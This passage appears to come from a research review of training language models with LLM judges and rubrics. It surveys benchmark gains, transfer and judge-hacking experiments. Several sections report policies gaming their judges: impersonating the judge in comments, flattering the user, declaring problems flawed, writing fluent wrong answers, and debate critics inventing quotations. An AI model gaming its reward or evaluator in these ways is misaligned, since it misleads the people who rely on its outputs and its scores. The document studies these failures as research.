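*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts and trained separate policies for medicine, science, writing, chat and following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called Rubicon-preview, concentrating on creative and emotional tasks. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained on everyday requests to chatbots, *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025)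 on requests for long pieces of writing, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) on college exam questions.

| Run | Policy | Training judge | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | gpt-oss-120B | HealthBench | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Critic models with rubrics | Average of seven benchmarks | 65.3 | 70.5 |
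| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120B | BiGGen Bench (general requests) | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, after extra reading | Qwen2.5-72B, trained on human preferences | Arena-Write (rating) | Over 1,000 | 1,447 |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 7B model that sees the correct answer | Exam questions | 15.0 | 31.2 |

Each test has its own scale, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows. All five rows support claim 1, that a policy improves on new prompts of the kind it trained on.

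### Medical advice

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether training with a rubric produces a better policy than training with a plain score from 1 to 10. They trained the same model both ways, with the same judge. In the first version of their work, the policy trained on plain scores reached 24.9% on a 1,000-conversation sample of HealthBench, and the one trained on rubrics reached 31.9%, according to a summary by their company, Scale AI. In a revised version, they trained policies on about 3,500 other HealthBench conversations, and the gap was wider, with 23.9% for plain scores and 35.9% for rubrics.

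Part of this gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. The policy scored 32.0% when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 31.7% when trained with a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer and used no rubric. Rubrics alone or reference answers alone therefore added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Rubrics written by human experts did about as well as the best machine-written ones, at 34.8%.

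Li and colleagues report a much larger gain. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, proposed criteria for each prompt. A model merged these into a rubric and refined it by comparing two excellent answers, much as in *Chasing the Tail*. Reinforcement learning on these rubrics raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 22.8 to 66.2 on HealthBench. When the model was fine-tuned on 30,000 answers by GPT-5.1 before reinforcement learning, it reached 69.3, above the 67.2 that Li and colleagues list for the much larger GPT-5.

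The low starting score exaggerates the gain, because a base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The official chat version of the same model scored 46.7 with its reasoning mode off. Reinforcement learning alone beat that score by 19.5 points and the full recipe beat it by 22.6, still a large gain for a model of this size.

Li and colleagues reused Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and replaced only the rubrics with their own, which raised the trained policy's score from 47.7 to 62.1.

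Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models beat GPT-5 on five of the eight benchmarks for which they give both scores. They led by 86.2 to 77.6 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics, but ResearchQA was also a source of their training prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-5 led by 85.7 to 58.5. Both are science benchmarks, so the contrast suggests that training taught the models to write answers that score well on rubrics, without bringing their scientific ability close to GPT-5's.

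### Fiction and long-form writing

Wu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write pieces of up to several thousand words. The reward gave equal weight to three scores: suitable length, writing quality, and format and lack of repetition. The quality score came from a reward model they had trained on human comparisons of texts, so their judge had more human guidance than an off-the-shelf model.

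Wu and colleagues tracked progress on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests. A language model compares the policy's text with texts by six other models, and the wins and losses determine a chess-style rating. The policy's rating rose from 200 to over 600 when it was trained to write straight away, and to about 1,200 when it was trained to plan first. Wu and colleagues then trained the starting model on an extra 30 billion tokens (word pieces), mostly from books, reports and papers, before repeating the reinforcement learning. This version reached 1,447, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 1,343.

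On a second benchmark, WritingBench, the final model averaged 8.69 out of 10, the highest of the models tested and just ahead of Qwen3-235B at 8.68. Its weakest of the six areas was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base on creative writing, using a pairwise judge built from the same base model. The judge writes principles suited to the request, then criticises two texts and scores each. During training, it compares the policy's answers to each prompt with one of those answers picked at random, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Answers that beat the randomly picked one get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1.

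Jia and colleagues compared this pairwise method with training the same model on single scores from a conventional reward model. They describe a typical failure of single-score training, in which the policy ends its text with a long explanation of how well it has met the request, even when it has not. The pairwise version improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better. A separate reward model measured that improvement, so the evidence for it also depends on a learned scorer.

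Results from 2026 are less favourable to reinforcement learning on fiction. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model rose from 44.9 to 76.3 on WritingBench, compared with 63.6 for the official chat version. But on a creative-writing benchmark, it scored 62.9 with reinforcement learning alone, below the chat version's 64.6. Training it to imitate GPT-5.1's answers gave 66.9, and combining the two methods gave 70.4. A four-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 40.0, again slightly below the chat version.

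Rubicon-preview, trained from a model that was already a capable assistant, improved on creative writing from 77.8 to 81.9. Its largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Excluding Judgemark lowers the average gain from 5.2 points across seven benchmarks to 3.9 across six.

### Transfer to other kinds of task

Claim 2, that a policy improves on kinds of task its training never covered, has less support. Shen and colleagues designed the clearest test of it among the rubric-based runs. They trained two small models on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, then tested the models on BiGGen Bench, which resembles those prompts, and on the hard part of HealthBench, which does not.

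Their rubrics came from recursive rubric decomposition, in which GPT-4o proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, GPT-4o splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The procedure discards criteria that duplicate others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it gives less weight to correlated criteria.

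| Policy | Training reward | BiGGen Bench (near) | HealthBench-Hard (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 77.9 | 55.9 |
| | LLM judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| | Decomposed rubrics | 82.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| | LLM judge without a rubric | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| | Decomposed rubrics | 71.1 | 49.3 |

With decomposed rubrics, both models gained more on the far test than on the near one. Even training with a judge that had no rubric raised Llama's medical score by seven points, although Llama's score on general requests fell slightly. The effects of training on everyday chat evidently carried over to medicine.

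Qwen3-4B may have mostly learned to be more thorough. On the medical test, it gained 16 points for following instructions and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy. Both benchmarks use rubrics, as training did. A model that learns to cover more in its answers will score higher on almost any rubric, so the gains could carry over even though the subject changed.

Tests with exact answers avoid this problem. Rubicon-preview's average over five such benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming barely changed, falling from 73.8 to 73.4. It gained 4.2 points on one mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems, and lost 4.3 on programming. Huang and colleagues present these results as evidence that training on creative tasks did not damage other abilities. That is a fair reading, but the results don't show that the gains carried over to those abilities.

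They also found that improving one ability could weaken another, which they call the "seesaw effect". Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points. Training only on instruction following lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. Training on the two in separate stages reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retested Rubicon-preview and found that it had improved on several open-ended benchmarks but had become worse at following instructions. A policy trained from the same starting model with a mixture of rubrics and exact checks improved on every benchmark in that comparison, so the trade-off may depend on the reward.

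Two runs show transfer from written answers to multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained policy scored 7% higher in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond than the one trained on plain scores. Li and colleagues' science policy rose from 38.8 to 58.4 with reinforcement learning alone, while the official chat version scored 51.1. These answers are marked against a key, so the gains can't come from fitting a grader's taste better. But only the format was new, because Gunjal and colleagues chose training questions to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, and Li and colleagues used some of those training questions.

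Su and colleagues report the broadest transfer. They removed the multiple-choice options from a large bank of exam questions in 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics, so that the policy had to write its own answers. A judge compared the final line of each response with the correct answer, and the reward was the probability the judge assigned to a match. They then tested the policy, without further training, on eight other benchmarks (their abstract counts seven). Its average score rose from 38.9% to 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and from 26.8% to 34.0% on three covering science and general knowledge.

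Most of that transfer did not depend on the LLM judge. On the same benchmarks, a policy trained with a simple program that checked for an exact match reached 49.6% in mathematics and 31.7% elsewhere, which was one point and 2.3 points lower than with the judge. The judge helped more on the exam questions themselves, where wording varies and exact matching rejects many correct answers. With one update rule, the policy scored 31.2% with the judge and 24.2% with exact matching. All of these tasks have a single right answer, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between, for example, fiction and research plans.

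### Policies that outscore their judges

Su and colleagues' run also appears to support claim 3, that a policy can exceed what its judge could produce. Their 7B judge was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which answered 22.6% of the exam questions correctly. The policy trained with the 7B judge answered 31.2% correctly, and the policy trained with the 72B model as judge answered 30.3%.

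But the judge was given the correct answer each time, so it only had to check whether the policy's answer matched. The policy had also been trained on data from this exam, unlike the larger model. Fine-tuning the small model on that data without a judge brought its score to 23.1%, already level with the larger model's.

Writing is a closer test because it has no answer key. Wu and colleagues built their reward model on Qwen2.5-72B. The chat version of that model scored 7.90 on WritingBench, while the 32-billion-parameter policy scored 8.12 without extra pretraining and 8.69 with it. A third model, fine-tuned on 50,000 human-annotated samples, assigned these scores, so they do not depend on the judge used in training. This is some evidence that a policy can write better than the model that judges it. However, the reward model was also trained on human comparisons, which may have given it information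 that the chat version lacked, and the policy's lead without extra pretraining was only 0.22 points.

Rubrics can also let a weak model train a stronger one. Li and colleagues repeated their medical run with the same rubrics but different graders. With the largest grader, which had 235 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 66.4 on HealthBench. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, half the policy's size, it scored 60.3, achieving about 86% of the gain it made with their usual grader. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that a policy improved on hard tasks by grading itself against rubrics, although HealthBench was the only test.

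In these cases the grader is only one part of the judge. Frontier models or physicians had already worked out what a good answer should contain, and the grader checked each point. Su and colleagues' judge relied on an answer key, and Wu and colleagues' relied on human preferences. These runs therefore show that a policy can outperform the model that grades its answers, but they do not test whether it can outperform all the sources of knowledge behind the grades.

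### Whether scores were still rising when training stopped

The published curves offer little support for Claim 4, that improvement continues without a plateau. Li and colleagues tracked their medical policy's HealthBench score during training. It rose quickly and then levelled off, with accuracy, completeness and communication improving together.

Wu and colleagues' ratings also converged, after about 150 steps. The final level depended on the starting model, as theory would suggest. With the same reward, the original model reached about 1,200 and the model with extra reading reached about 1,400. The extra reading made almost no difference when the models were fine-tuned on example texts instead (964 against 971). Some of the limit that appears to come from the judge may therefore come from the policy's own knowledge.

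Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with decomposed rubrics and saw a much larger gain in training reward than on BiGGen Bench. The reward climbed steeply in the first 50 to 100 steps and was still improving at the end, when it was 150% to 160% above its starting value. The same policy's BiGGen Bench score rose by only 4.9 points, or 6%. With two earlier kinds of rubric, the training reward levelled off at a gain of 10% to 20%, but these percentages are hard to compare because each kind of rubric defines its own reward, and a stricter rubric leaves the reward more room to rise.

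*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with criteria written by experts. The average training reward rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter, so the gain did not come from longer answers. The experiment also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new prompts.

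### Better answers or a better fit to the grader

A higher score from a language model can mean that the answers are better, or that they fit the preferences of such graders more closely. In several of these runs, these explanations are hard to separate because the training judge and the grader are related. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader for Gunjal and colleagues' policies. Arena-Write's grader is from the same model family as Wu and colleagues' reward model. Li and colleagues used different models as judge and grader, but both scored answers against long lists of criteria.

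Scores on writing benchmarks depend heavily on the grading. Huang and colleagues reported that Rubicon-preview scored 80.1 on WritingBench and 81.9 on creative writing, while Li and colleagues reported 72.8 and 66.8 for the same model. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the two groups nearly agreed, at 81.7 and 82.9. The differences on the writing benchmarks, 7 and 15 points, are larger than the gains of about 4 points that Huang and colleagues attribute to training. Scores within one study are still comparable if the grading stays the same, but a claim to beat a model whose score comes from another source, as with GPT-5 on HealthBench, is less secure.

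The researchers mainly reply that their judges agree with people. Li and colleagues compared human and machine verdicts on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge with seven billion parameters scored 0.58, and those with 30 billion or more scored between 0.74 and 0.80. Su and colleagues checked 500 verdicts against human ones and also found strong agreement. Gunjal and colleagues paired about 3,000 answers that medical practitioners had approved with altered versions of them. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric.

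These checks answer only part of the objection. Agreement on individual criteria shows that a model can tell whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects, for example, but not that an answer meeting all the criteria is good advice. Gunjal and colleagues' altered answers also differ from those of a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with the judge. A judge may detect deliberate damage to a good answer and still overrate an answer that training has fitted to the judge's weaknesses.

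An example from Shen and colleagues shows how a rubric can stop matching the request as it is expanded. A user wants a sales email that is as short as possible. The first rubric has seven criteria, one of which limits the email to 100 words. After decomposition it has 30, including an analogy, a case study, dollar figures, statistics and an account of the technical methods. One criterion still mentions brevity, but the word limit is gone. Even if a grader marked all 30 criteria exactly as a person would, the highest-scoring email would still be far too long.

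Rubrics can also fail to penalise mistakes. Li and colleagues tried including criteria that subtract points for errors, but the policy's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, probably because graders apply such criteria unreliably. They therefore trained only on criteria that add points, so a false statement lowers the reward only if it causes the answer to miss one of those criteria.

Huang and colleagues saw reward hacking in early runs, when their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They studied the answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote an extra rubric against the patterns they found. The rubric gives zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or comments on its own quality. This allowed longer training, but the rubric covers only the tricks they had noticed. Other groups retrain the judge as the policy changes.

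Human comparisons of the finished texts are a more direct check. Three annotators compared Wu and colleagues' final model with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B and preferred Wu and colleagues' model overall, though they declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did on the same task. This supports the claim that the model writes well, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward model, because the comparison did not include the policy before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues collected human ratings on a large scale and found that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect them.

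Few of these runs had people compare the same policy's answers before and after training, although researchers have asked experts to do this for research plans. Without that comparison, a benchmark gain could hide a loss of quality that the grader misses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies trained on RubricHub's medical, writing and chat prompts scored higher but gave worse answers.

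## Experiments that hide the correct answers from the judge

When a policy's reward rises, its answers may be getting better or may only be fitting the judge better. Researchers can distinguish the two by training on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, and hiding those answers from the judge. The reward still comes from the judge, and researchers use the correct answers only to measure how often the policy is right, so they can see when reward and accuracy diverge.

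These experiments hide the correct answers from the judge to imitate tasks that have no answer key. The correct answers would be a better reward if the aim were only to teach mathematics, and most of the experiments include a comparison run that uses them as the reward.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits the difference between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy into two parts:

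pass rate − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of answers that are right × share of right answers rejected)

Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 72%, close to the true accuracy of 70%, because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If training makes the answers more persuasive, the judge might accept 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The pass rate then rises to 96%, although accuracy is still 70%. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which is five points for a policy that is right 95% of the time.

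### A policy that overtook its judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used the most capable models of any of these experiments. The researchers trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour. The judge received the written solution but not the policy's private reasoning.

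On held-out problems, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge, Flash Lite, solved only 66.7% of these problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that. The policy therefore exceeded its judge's accuracy by about six points before the judge's errors stopped it from improving. A policy trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so training with the judge achieved more than half of that gain.

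This is stronger evidence for claim 3, that a policy can exceed what its judge could produce, than the benchmark results for rubric-trained policies, because Flash Lite had no answer key and no rubric from a better model. The comparison slightly favours the policy, because Flash Lite made one attempt at each problem but gave eight verdicts on each solution. Kenton and colleagues also chose a policy with more potential than the judge, so the judge may have drawn out ability that the larger model already had.

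To follow the judge's decline, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they are perfect:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. In the example of 100 questions, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 84% to 72%, but the coefficient falls from 0.61 to 0.20 because the judge now rejects hardly any wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' run, the coefficient fell steadily during training.

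Changes in the policy's solutions explain much of this. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a second reviewer. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

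Without the correct answers, a developer would see only that the reward was rising and wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues therefore think keeping accuracy at its peak matters more than raising the peak slightly.

Kenton and colleagues tried two simple remedies, and both did worse than the plain judge. The first required the policy to set out its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster. The second had the judge pick the better of two solutions, and the policy hacked this pairwise judge faster because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Yang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues had reported better results from pairwise judging on reports and fiction, but they measured those gains with learned scorers. Kenton and colleagues' pairwise test was only preliminary, and the difference in findings may reflect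 the different tasks. Their test does show that a pairwise judge can be easier to hack than a plain one, even when one of the two solutions is correct.

### Small policies that did not improve

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found almost no gain in accuracy with much smaller models. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The smaller policy trained against seven judges and the larger one against five, with two to four runs for each of the 12 pairings. The judges answered only yes or no, without reasoning first, and a more confident yes gave the policy a higher reward.

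Wang then tested the policies on 200 new problems. In none of the 12 pairings did average accuracy rise by more than four percentage points at any stage. The smaller policy started at 33%, and its results were as follows:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy at the start (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted, start → end | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
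| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last figures in the third column are averages over steps 101 to 150.

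Wang repeated the training, using the correct answers to compute the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. It might not have learned much from any reward in so short a run.

The Qwen2.5-7B judge initially accepted 80% of the smaller policy's right answers and 16% of its wrong ones. In theory, a judge with slightly worse error rates could raise accuracy from 30% to 96% if its errors were random. In Wang's experiment, accuracy did not change, and by the end the judge accepted wrong answers about three times as often as at the start. The brief training is part of the reason accuracy did not improve, but the rise in accepted errors is also consistent with the policy learning to produce mistakes the judge misses.

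Most of those mistakes were fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error. In one problem about pictures drawn by three children, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were usually shorter than the ones they rejected, so the policies did not succeed by writing more.

#### Gains that were only sharpening

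In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of correct answers among the policies' training samples rose early on, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang traced most of the increase to sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured.

The test compared the same model's answers under random sampling, which is used in training and sometimes leads the policy away from its best answer, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. After 50 training steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose 23 points with random sampling but only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, a gain within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent, and it could solve few problems that its greedy answers had previously got wrong.

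Wang found the same pattern in all four improving pairings he checked. It also appeared after 50 steps of training on the correct answers, so sharpening alone is not a sign of hacking. But a developer who looked only at training samples would have overestimated how much the policies had learned.

#### Better judges were harder to fool

Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of the judge's remaining resistance that the policy overcame:

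fooled fraction = (wrong answers accepted now − wrong answers accepted at the start) / (1 − wrong answers accepted at the start)

For the Qwen2.5-7B judge and the smaller policy, the fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, the fooled fraction tended to be lower when the judge was more accurate at the start. The correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14.

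Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, and it did not seem to. The Qwen2.5-3B judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7B judge was of the larger one, yet the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of one half 3.5 times sooner. A judge's own accuracy may therefore matter more than its lead, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment hardly tests the case of a weak judge and a strong policy that Kenton and colleagues studied.

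Kenton and colleagues' policy made real progress before it began to hack, while Wang's made little or none. Kenton and colleagues used far more capable models, and their judge worked through each solution at length. Either difference could explain the contrast, because neither experiment varied them one at a time.

### Mistakes that fool other judges

Zhou's results suggest that when a policy learns to exploit the judge it is trained on, a second judge cannot be relied on to catch it. Zhou had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to GSM8K problems. Zhou trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. To keep accuracy low and leave room for hacking, Zhou told the policy to answer without reasoning first.

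After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by only three points, so the model learned little mathematics from this recipe under either reward. The pass rate became inflated only when the judge provided the reward.

Zhou then showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in training. A Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 77% of those it gave after. The share rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. A panel of three judges from different families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed more than half of the wrong answers.

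Training the policy against such a panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not involved in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Wang found weaker transfer in a smaller check of the same kind. Mistakes that fooled the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge hardly ever fooled a Llama judge, but mistakes that fooled the 3B and 7B versions sometimes did.

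When it could reason, Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems itself, yet it accepted about 90% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution lowered the acceptance rate only to 72%. When it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. Zhou concludes that a proposed answer anchors the judge, which then checks whether the solution looks right instead of solving the problem.

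Zhou also used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Using this judge as the reward prevented the policy from inflating its pass rate, but its accuracy stayed flat.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, this made an eight-billion-parameter judge harder to fool, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to fool because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can match, as two numbers can. A judge that wrote its own short story first could not evaluate another story by checking whether the two matched.

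Hacking is not inevitable in this set-up. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, and the pass rate did not rise in two of five runs. When the Qwen policy could reason and started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, its pass rate and accuracy differed by only nine percentage points, as expected from the formula for the gap.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep the judge reliable by showing it an argument against each solution. In their debate set-up, one copy of the policy, the solver, writes a solution and another copy, the critic, argues against it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six of its eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both copies share the same weights, so a single model learns to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

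Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Using the correct answers had raised it to 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference (2.1 of 4.7 points). More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The policy stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

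The improvement in the peak is small, and its size is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different settings, three judge-only runs and a single run with correct answers. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. Training the critic does seem to matter, since critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone.

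#### The critic also hacks the judge

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each attack to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They expect that critics will normally learn to hack the judge in debate training unless something restrains the players. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

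Even with the limit, the critic's arguments were often poor. It sometimes pointed out real gaps in a solution, and other times quibbled over the wording of the problem. One version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did this, because it was rewarded only when the solver lost.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend this partly by pointing out that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They accept a dishonest critic if it forces the solver to write solutions that withstand attack, and compare its role to a motivated defence lawyer's. They concede that the critic's use of bold type, capitals and claims of "catastrophic" flaws looks like judge hacking.

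Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it more. With this reply, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic. The quality of argument did not improve in the same way, as the critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

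The critic's reward had levelled off early in the main runs, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better. They used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A model can evidently recognise a wrong solution and still struggle to convince a weaker judge, so debate may be limited by a judge that is unreliable or hard to persuade.

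#### Other results on debate

In other experiments, critics have also both helped and exploited judges. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work on an easier set of mathematics problems, in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic increasingly swayed the judge with spurious objections. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters, and found that it helped more than hearing from one model alone, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

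*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports worse outcomes in a related game between a prover and an estimator. The trained models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave it no useful information. The game's rules reward honest argument in theory, but gradient-based training did not reliably produce honest strategies. The gains that Kenton and colleagues report may therefore depend on carefully balanced rules, including the word limit.

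### What carries over to new questions

The test problems in all of these experiments were new to the policy, so both improvement and hacking had carried over from the training problems. Kenton and colleagues found that training carried over better when the reward came from the judge's verdicts than when it came from the correct answers. The policy rewarded for correct answers scored much higher on training problems than on validation problems, and this gap was smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. The difference between the two gaps grew when they trained on only a fifth of the data.

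The policy's accuracy was falling, so this result does not mean that it was learning better mathematics from the judge. Kenton and colleagues have not established the cause, but they suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A comment that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, while a trick for factorising polynomials helps with only a few. If this explanation is right, a small gap between training and validation reward is weak evidence that a policy has learned anything useful.

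In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) directly examined what a policy carries over from its judge to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge marked it right and 0 if the judge marked it wrong, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the judge would mark the answer right more than half the time.

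The judge's knowledge of particular answers hardly carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with the untrained model under a simple rule, where the model samples 32 answers and says "I don't know" when too few agree. On new questions, policies trained on the correct answers did no better than this rule, and neither did policies trained by a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. If a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy repeated it for that question, but the effect almost vanished on other questions.

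When the judge rejected correct answers to a whole kind of question, the policy largely stopped answering questions of that kind. One judge accepted so many answers at its default setting that the policy never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judge stricter. The stricter judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that never appeared in training, the Llama policy then declined to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it still had the knowledge.

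To check the cause, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. In one test, the policy refused 5% of questions about former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. Its overall refusal rate barely changed, so the usual statistics would not have revealed the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

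The form of answers also carried over. In all eight runs that tested this, training with a judge that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions. In general, a policy can apply a judge's preference elsewhere if it can recognise when the preference applies, either from the type of question or from the form of its own answer. A single wrong fact provides no such cue, but a policy can use an authoritative tone in any answer.

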